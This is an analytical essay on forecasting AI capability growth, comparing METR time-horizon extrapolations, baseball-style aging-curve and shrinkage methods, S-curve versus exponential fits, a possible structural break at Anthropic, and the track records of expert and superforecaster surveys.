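Going from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December requires a doubling time of about 108 days. That is almost exactly METR's estimate for the period since 2024 on the original suite, and slower than its estimate on the second suite. The revision was consistent with a published trend, but it applied almost no shrinkage to either the growth rate or the new model's level. Starting from 12 hours and averaging the 210-day and 135-day rates would have given about 48 hours. The forecast would have been lower still if Opus 4.6's starting level had also been pulled partway toward the earlier trend, which put a model released that month at about 7 hours.

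A formula using only the horizons would have ignored the compiler and the other projects. Cotra was right to use them because they were evidence about the same ability. It is harder to say how much they should have moved the forecast, since she thought agents were much better at precisely specified projects than at tasks like METR's.

She also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project lasting months usually consists of many smaller jobs. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length by dividing up the work. She expected this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it.

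In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of her other predictions for the year, Cotra repeated that the time-horizon forecast had looked clearly too conservative by March. The review also gives a reason to be cautious about early verdicts, because she had decided that one of her mathematics predictions had clearly failed but found the case more ambiguous when she examined it.

### Score the forecasts

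Nobody can score the year-end forecasts on METR's second suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. Opus 4.6 does allow an early check. The long-run rate, the 2025 rate and the equal-weight forecast all predicted a horizon between 6 and 7.5 hours for February 2026, and METR measured about 12 hours. All three forecasts were too low by 0.7 to 0.9 doublings, but the measurement had a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, so this one miss is weak evidence that growth had sped up.

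Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table compares the forecasts with that figure and measures each miss in doublings, so a forecast of half the correct value is as large a miss as a forecast of twice that value.

| Forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time it implies | Miss against 27 hours |
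|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 19 hours | 210 days | −0.5 |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 177 days | −0.2 |
| Equal weights | 27 hours | 164 days | 0.0 |
| 2025 rate | 39 hours | 135 days | +0.5 |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours | under 108 days | over +1.9 |

Equal weights appear to be perfect, and Cotra's January forecast appears better than her revision. Neither conclusion is safe.

METR published its figures on November 20, almost six weeks before the forecasts' target date. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Another six weeks at that rate would raise 27 hours to 35, and the forecast from the 2025 rate would then be closer than the one from equal weights. Loose reporting can also change the ranking. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the same METR update as showing that models can finish tasks of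 about a work week. If that is taken literally as 40 hours, the forecast from the 2025 rate would be almost exactly right.

The change of tasks is a bigger problem. When METR replaced its original suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 0.6 doublings, slightly more than the gap between the 19-hour and 27-hour forecasts. If a forecast made on one suite matches a result from another, a similar shift could easily be the reason.

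Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 27 hours in about a year implies a doubling time of roughly 150 days, but METR's new figure is 110. If the horizon really doubled every 110 days over that year, it grew nearly tenfold, and Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only about 2.8 hours on the new tasks. In that case, both of the January forecasts that used shrinkage underestimated growth, and the harder tasks happened to offset the error by lowering every model's measured horizon. Cotra's March revision would have been about right on the growth rate but off by a factor of almost four on the reported horizon.

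This is only a possibility, because the 110-day rate may not describe that particular year. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks would be a much better test, because the forecaster could compare growth factors instead of hours. The predicted growth factors were 3.7 from the long-run rate, 5.4 from equal weights and 7.8 from the 2025 rate. If Opus 4.5 scored 5 hours on the new tasks, the observed factor would be 5.4, and equal weights would have some support. If it scored 3 hours, the factor would be 9, higher than all three predictions.

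Even a match on an unchanged suite would be weak evidence for the weight, because any result between 19 and 39 hours fits some weight between zero and one, and a forecaster could choose that weight after seeing the result. Nobody registered the equal-weight forecast in January 2026, and its inputs were rough enough that small changes to them could have moved it by several hours. Cotra did publish her forecast in advance, and its range of 15 to 40 hours contains the November figure.

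## Choose the shape of the growth curve

The long-run rate and the 2025 rate give different forecasts of the time horizon, but both forecasts use a constant doubling time. That is a reasonable simplification over one year. Over several years, a forecaster also has to decide whether growth will slow, hold steady or speed up. Baseball analysts make a similar decision when they estimate an aging curve, and they can base it on thousands of past careers.

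### How analysts estimate aging curves

Marcel adjusts a player's projection by a fixed percentage for each year he is above or below 29. More detailed systems estimate the curve from data, and *Projections* describes two popular methods. *Regression on age* treats every season by every player as a separate observation and fits a curve of performance against age. The *delta method* takes players who appeared in two consecutive seasons, averages their changes in performance from one age to the next, and joins those averages into a curve.

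Dropouts bias both methods, because teams don't release players at random. Suppose four hitters are 33 years old. Two have a true-talent wOBA of .360 and two have .320, and all four will lose 10 points of talent by age 34. At 33, one hitter in each pair has 20 points of good luck and the other has 20 points of bad luck. Teams then release the hitter with the lowest wOBA, and the other three have no luck, good or bad, at 34.

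| Hitter | True talent at 33 | Observed at 33 | Observed at 34 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .360 | .380 | .350 | −30 |
| B | .360 | .340 | .350 | +10 |
| C | .320 | .340 | .310 | −30 |
| D | .320 | .300 | Released | |
| Average of everyone playing | | .340 | .337 | −3 |
| Average of A, B and C | | .353 | .337 | −17 |

Regression on age compares everyone who played at 33 with everyone who played at 34, and gives a decline of only 3 points. This curve is too flat because the released hitter was weaker than average, so his absence raises the average at 34. The delta method compares only the three hitters who played at both ages, and gives a decline of 17 points. This curve is too steep because the hitters who kept their jobs had been lucky at 33, on average, and lost that luck the next year.

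Hockey shows how badly regression on age can go wrong. Schuckers, Lopez and Macdonald (2021), in *Estimation of Player Aging Curves Using Regression and Imputation*, studied 2,276 forwards who had played in the National Hockey League. About 63% of them were in the league at age 23 or 24, but only about 9% at age 36. When they fitted a curve to the observed seasons without allowing for differences in talent, scoring appeared to rise after age 33, because only very good players last that long.

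They tried to correct this by filling in the unseen seasons. They fitted a curve to the observed seasons, used it to simulate how the absent players would have performed, and refitted the curve to the real and simulated seasons together. Then they repeated the simulation with the new curve. In some versions they capped the simulated performances at the 75th percentile of players in the league at that age, on the theory that a player much better than that would have been playing in the league.

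The study compared methods on simulated careers from age 18 to 40, for which the true curve was known. Two methods tied for the smallest error. Both gave each player his own talent level, but one filled in unobserved seasons without a cap and the other used only observed seasons. Filling in the gaps added almost nothing once the model allowed for talent. This makes sense because the filled-in seasons came from a curve fitted to the observed ones and contained no new information.

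The result may not apply to every sport. In the simulation, a player's chance of appearing depended on his cumulative record, so one unlucky season had a limited effect on that chance. For the four hitters above, giving each player his own talent level would produce a 17-point decline, the same as the delta method and 7 points more than the true decline.

The assumed shape also mattered. Some earlier baseball studies had assumed a parabola, which has to rise and fall symmetrically around its peak. When Schuckers and colleagues compared methods, the parabola typically matched the true shape worst.

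### What could replace age in AI

Forecasts of AI usually plot capabilities against calendar time, because every released model has a date. The date stands in for the growth in spending, computing power, research staff and ideas that drives improvement. If any of these starts growing at a different rate, a curve based on dates will mislead.

Training compute is closer to a cause of progress than the date is. If developers ran short of chips, a curve based on compute would predict slower progress, while one based on dates would not. But many developers no longer publish their compute, and the forecaster would have to forecast compute as well as its effects. A curve based on compute can also miss progress that comes from better methods. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

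A third possibility is a benchmark's maturity, meaning how far scores have climbed from its floor toward its ceiling. AI does have completed trajectories on this measure, because models have saturated many tests. A forecaster could average those trajectories to predict how quickly scores on a new test will rise. But scores flatten near the ceiling because few questions remain for models to get right, so the flattening isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving.

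A baseball forecaster can project a 22-year-old's career by averaging the careers of retired players, but general AI capability has no completed trajectory to average. Individual models don't provide one either, because developers replace them instead of letting them age.

### Three curves that look alike at first

Very different curves can fit the same data when there is only one unfinished trajectory. Suppose a time horizon is 1 hour today and 2 hours in six months. An *exponential* curve keeps doubling every six months. An *S-shaped* curve starts out almost exponential and then flattens toward a ceiling, set here at 10 hours. On a *faster-than-exponential* curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, here 20% less.

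| Month | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 3.6 hours | 4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 18 | 5.6 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 24 | 7.4 hours | 16 hours | 148 hours |

At month 12, the highest and lowest curves are less than half a doubling apart. That is no more than the standard error of a typical METR estimate, so a forecaster could not use one new model's result to tell the curves apart. By month 24, they differ by a factor of 20. The fastest curve reaches infinity at month 30, because its doubling times of 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on add up to 30 months. Its growth must therefore slow before then.

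Epoch AI compared eight shapes by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted the later ones, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was the error over the following six months. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. (Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

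Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the winning shape, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The winning shape describes the arrival of reasoning models well, but a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

Forecasters can't determine the curve's shape from the data, so they also argue from causes. The usual argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI can speed up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that better AI would make researchers faster, and faster researchers would produce better AI sooner. She adds that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Unless computing power grows faster, AI's contribution to research therefore has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace. Whether growth compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

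### The February 2026 argument for a slowdown

The argument for an S-curve is that a technique gives large gains at first and smaller ones later. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of AI models. METR also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten, was far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applied the S-curve argument to METR's time horizons, fitting a curve to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The inflection point of that curve was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

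An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. A straight line between them gives about 114 minutes on June 6. If the inflection point fell on that date, the ceiling would be twice as high, at about 3.8 hours.

Later models far exceeded that ceiling, so the simple S-curve failed. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 4.8 hours on the same suite, though with a very wide interval. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on the second suite. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.55 times as long on that suite as on the first, and scaling the ceiling by that ratio gives about 5.9 hours, half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. By November, public models had reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

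The S-curve's good fit to the earlier data was weak evidence. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured these errors in raw time, which gives the latest models most of the weight. A 10% miss on a horizon of 170 minutes adds 400 times as much squared error as a 10% miss on one of 8.5 minutes. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where those two misses count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable.

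They also proposed a more interesting model, in which the time horizon is a product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here *base* is what an AI model can do without step-by-step reasoning, *reasoning* is the quality of that reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. Each ability follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The curves therefore predicted that growth would slow from mid-2026 unless a new breakthrough sustained it.

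There is a proof that a product of staggered S-curves can rise roughly exponentially until the last component reaches its inflection point. So a long exponential trend can come from a series of techniques whose gains eventually level off. Extrapolating the trend means assuming that the next technique will arrive before growth slows.

Kinniment and colleagues found no obvious slowdown in November 2026, when they estimated a doubling time of about 110 days. METR's earlier estimates for the period since 2024 were 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the second. Because the tasks changed, these figures show no clear slowdown or acceleration. A doubling time also averages over many months of releases, so a slowdown that began in June would only partly show up by November.

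The two-part model is harder to reject than the simple S-curve, because its supporters can attribute any continued growth to a new component, such as AI-assisted research. To make the model testable, a forecaster would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth to expect without one.

In February, Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. But the later conference version, *Position*, replaced the question in the original title with the statement that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

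### A possible break at Anthropic

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a trend, after which older data are misleading. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed recent attempt to find one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

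METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Around October 2025, the rate of improvement on AECI rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. For scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's own index. Linear growth on such an index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon, so if the index rises twice as fast, the time horizon doubles in about half the time.

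The estimated speedup was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Chance seems an unlikely explanation because the confidence interval excludes 1, but the estimated size of the break depends heavily on the method.

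The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The 1.9 is therefore a poor default for forecasting the whole field.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would be about 11 of the extra 14 index points a year. It called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR also thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure.

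The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. The same change in training methods may have caused both speedups, reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, Anthropic has caught up with a speedup that the field had already had, and there is less reason to expect another.

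Some of the change may also be a one-time jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, a model far stronger than its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no change in the underlying pace, but that the unreleased models METR added rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Unreleased models are a little like the unseen seasons in hockey, except that METR could observe some of them rather than simulate them.

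dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fit well. Starting from 15 points a year, that would mean gains of about 24 points in future years, while a jump alone would mean a return to 15. All these accounts describe much the same past, yet they give different forecasts.

### The cost of smoothing and the cost of reacting

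Marcel's weights show what happens when a forecaster averages across a break. Suppose an index gained 29 points last year and 15 in each of the two years before. Weights of 5, 4 and 3 give:

(5 × 29 + 4 × 15 + 3 × 15) / 12 = 20.8

If the new pace lasts, this forecast will be 8.2 points too low. The next year's forecast will be 25.5, still 3.5 points too low. The average won't match the new pace until the third year, once the old data have dropped out.

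Baseball forecasters can usually tolerate missing a hitter's sudden improvement. Most such improvements involve a lot of luck, and a projection system that misses a real one still has hundreds of other hitters to project. An AI forecaster predicting a single trend has no other forecasts to average the error with.

If last year's gain was a fluke and the pace returns to 15, a forecast of 29 based on that gain alone is 14 points too high, while the smoothed forecast is 5.8 points too high. More generally, suppose the true pace never changes and each year's measured gain has an independent error of the same typical size. The typical error of the 5/4/3 average is then 59% as large as that of last year's gain alone, because √(5² + 4² + 3²) / 12 = .59.

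After GPT-5's release, a forecaster who followed every fluctuation in 2025 would have expected the time horizon to grow 3.5-fold over the next year. Opus 4.5 alone would have raised that year-ahead forecast to 12-fold.

The right compromise depends on the probability that the break is real. If gains continue at 29 points a year with probability p and otherwise return to 15, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 15 + 14p. The smoothed forecast of 20.8 is therefore best only if p is about 42%. Tango chose his weights for hitters, and there is no reason to think they give the right probability for a break in AI progress.

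### Tell a break from noise

A forecaster can first check whether several successive models stay on the new line. A trend of 29 points a year pulls ahead of a trend of 15 by 3.5 points after three months and 7 points after six. If a model's gain typically misses its trend by 3 points, one model after three months is weak evidence of a faster trend, but a few models over six months can be strong evidence.

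The break should also still appear when its assumed date is changed, since a search through many dates can turn up a break in pure noise. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about the earlier speedup in time horizons, noted that a breakpoint as late as mid-2024 would still fit the graph. Several changes in training happened around then, so it is easy to choose a date that matches a favored cause.

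Agreement between measures helps if the measures are independent. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement artifact might explain both. Researchers build benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. A stronger test is to look at tasks where the proposed cause of a speedup should have little effect. For example, if reinforcement learning caused the 2024 speedup, progress should have sped up less on tasks that software can't easily check. Epoch AI raises this possibility, but it mostly measured programming and mathematics.

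A total can also accelerate without any of its parts doing so. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company has revenue of 80 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 20 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. A record line for AI capability can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

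New data should then move the probability gradually. Suppose a forecaster gives the break a 50% chance of continuing, which makes the forecast 22 points a year. The expected gain over the next six months is 14.5 points if the break continues and 7.5 if growth returns to the old pace. The actual gain is 12. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, that gain is about 2.2 times as likely under the break as under the old pace. The probability of the break rises to about 69%, and the forecast rises to 24.6 points a year.

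## Decide when to adjust for expert judgment

A trend line can use only existing measurements. An expert may know more, for example that a developer has trained a much better model but hasn't released it. But people also adjust forecasts for reasons that turn out to be wrong or irrelevant, as they did with playing time in baseball. AI forecasters have a shorter record to learn from, but it now includes a survey about 2025, a tournament from 2022 and the early results of a large expert panel.

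### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict what the best AI scores on five benchmarks would be a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. During those weeks, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose reported scores far exceeded the previous records on two of the benchmarks.

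The respondents were a fairly junior group that already expected fast progress, not a cross-section of AI experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results. About 73% claimed some experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

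| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

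RE-Bench scores the code a model starts with as 0 and an expert's solution as 1, so a model that outperforms that solution scores above 1.

On the four percentage benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 7, 20, 13 and 1 points, an average of about 10. A forecast that scores would stay where they were after o3 would have missed by 9, 47, 48 and 17 points, an average of about 30. On RE-Bench, the median forecast missed by 0.03, and the no-change forecast would have missed by 0.52.

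Two of the starting scores were wrong for this purpose. The 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was o3's best of five attempts, which the survey's rules didn't allow, and the best valid score in December was 62%. The organizers also didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's earlier o1 model on Cybench and found that it scored 45%. Correcting both scores leaves the average error of a no-change forecast at about 30 points, because one correction raises it and the other lowers it.

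The kind of correction that improved the FanGraphs fans' forecasts would have helped little here, because the misses went in both directions. The survey's median was too low by 6.6 points on average, but adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have reduced the average miss only from 10.1 points to 9.8.

### Compare judgment with a trend

A forecast of no change is too easy a baseline for judging AI forecasters. The survey asked for the best score achieved by a certain date, and a record can't fall, so no change was the lowest possible outcome on every benchmark. Anyone who expected moderate progress was almost certain to beat that baseline.

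Trend extrapolation is a harder test of expert judgment. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, noted that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study. It also suggested that experts might do better in AI, because long-term technical progress is often regular enough for them to use in their predictions.

The survey's background material includes enough earlier scores to estimate a rough trend on two of the benchmarks. The best OSWorld score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% about eight months later. Extending that rise for another year gives 54% if the trend is linear in log-odds and 43% if it is linear in percentage points. On RE-Bench, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 and the October version scored 0.61 under the same conditions. A straight line through those two scores reaches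 about 1.4 at the end of 2025.

The survey also asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. At that rate, it would reach $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's was on course to grow tenfold in the 15 months to the end of 2024, reaching $1 billion. Another year at that pace would bring it to $6.3 billion. There was only one figure for xAI, $0.1 billion, so this projection holds its revenue constant.

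| Question | Trend | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 54% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualized revenue | $25 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters beat the trend on both benchmarks but did much worse than it on revenue. This comparison is much closer than 10 points against 30, but it is rough, because each trend rests on very few measurements and nobody registered these calculations in advance. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which further weakens that result. FrontierMath had no trend to extrapolate when o3 was announced, because the benchmark was less than two months old.

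### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The median forecast of $16 billion was just over half of the actual $30.4 billion. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, but Epoch AI found little sign of this in the respondents' reasoning.

An outdated starting figure hurt the forecast more. The survey gave the combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August, but by the end of 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure accounts for about half of the miss. The rest comes from faster growth than forecast, since revenue grew 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion.

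Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but forecast only $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concludes that she probably multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor that seemed reasonable. She was too optimistic about most of the benchmarks.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The median respondent erred in the opposite direction on the survey's other question about society, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

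### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about catastrophic risks and related trends. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), participants worked in teams for four months, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. They last updated their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

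The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
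| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These misses are large, but they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four. The participants also overestimated progress in another technology, carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A rule such as "always raise the experts' number" would have improved the AI forecasts but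 made the carbon removal forecast worse.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which both formulas tend to predict well. No change would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks, so we can learn little about AI forecasting from this overall ranking.

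It is also unclear which kind of forecaster to ask. In the tournament, experts came closer than superforecasters on all four AI results. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more.

Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't settle who is right about the distant future. In the tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected such machines later.

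### Early results from the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most target dates are years away, but three forecasts can already be partly checked.

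The first concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that the leading models had each solved one problem before GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. That was still too low, but with so few problems, chance explains a good deal of the size of the miss.

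In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the usual 50%. The longest horizon at that rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace as the 50% one, extrapolating from 1.5 hours with the long-run doubling time of 210 days gives 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, while METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023 gives 5.8 hours. The experts' median was close to an extrapolation of the older, slower trend.

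In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, and people had solved one in 25 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed the equations could break down. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

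All three results suggest that experts expected too little progress, but scoring forecasts before their target dates biases the results toward that conclusion. If a forecast concerns the highest score by the end of 2026, a strong model could exceed it in January, but we can't know that the forecast was too high until the year ends. A fair count has to wait for the target dates and include every question.

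### Which reasons deserved an adjustment

The reasons people gave are more useful than the scores for deciding when to depart from a trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote for their Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low. Some had not extrapolated from existing results and said only that the benchmark seemed hard. The 35% starting score already reflected that difficulty, so the difficulty was no reason to expect slower improvement. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That was a real consideration, but they gave it too much weight.

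The forecasters' prediction for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. They argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that developers worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores on most benchmarks climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. One possible explanation is that the existing trend already reflected much of this. Developers had been working on the benchmark throughout 2024, which helped produce the trend, so adding points for their effort would count it twice.

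The announcement of o3 was different because it gave forecasters information that earlier FrontierMath scores didn't. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Forecasters overreacted, but they still ended up much closer. Part of the overreaction may have come from the announced score of 24%, which OpenAI measured itself. Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was closer to 19%.

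The panel's forecasters disagreed about the Millennium problems in a similar way. Those who gave low odds often cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high odds often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. A different company published the solution, about 20 months after the remark, but the remark was specific information about current work that the base rate couldn't include. (Forecasters had reason to discount it, since company leaders often make optimistic promises.)

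An adjustment also has to address the exact question being forecast. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving novices enough help with weapons, and Epoch AI scores the question as a yes on that basis. This scoring involves some judgment because OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025.

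A single surprising model is usually weak grounds for adjusting a forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher explains why he raised his forecasts in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, but he treated that as only modest evidence because some models are bound to be large improvements. He changed his mind when Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations.

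Sometimes good judgment mostly means trusting a trend that other people find implausible. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) attributes much of the best AI forecasters' success in predicting capabilities to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their record on politics and culture is worse.

AI systems can also supply this judgment. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. A forecaster can therefore ask several AI systems what the trend has left out, and should hold their suggestions to the same standard as an expert's.

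### A rule for adjustments

1. Name the information that is missing from the record. "A developer has announced a model that isn't in the data" qualifies, but "this benchmark looks hard" does not.
2. Write down the size of the adjustment before the outcome is known, with a separate number for each reason.
3. Keep the unadjusted forecast and score both.

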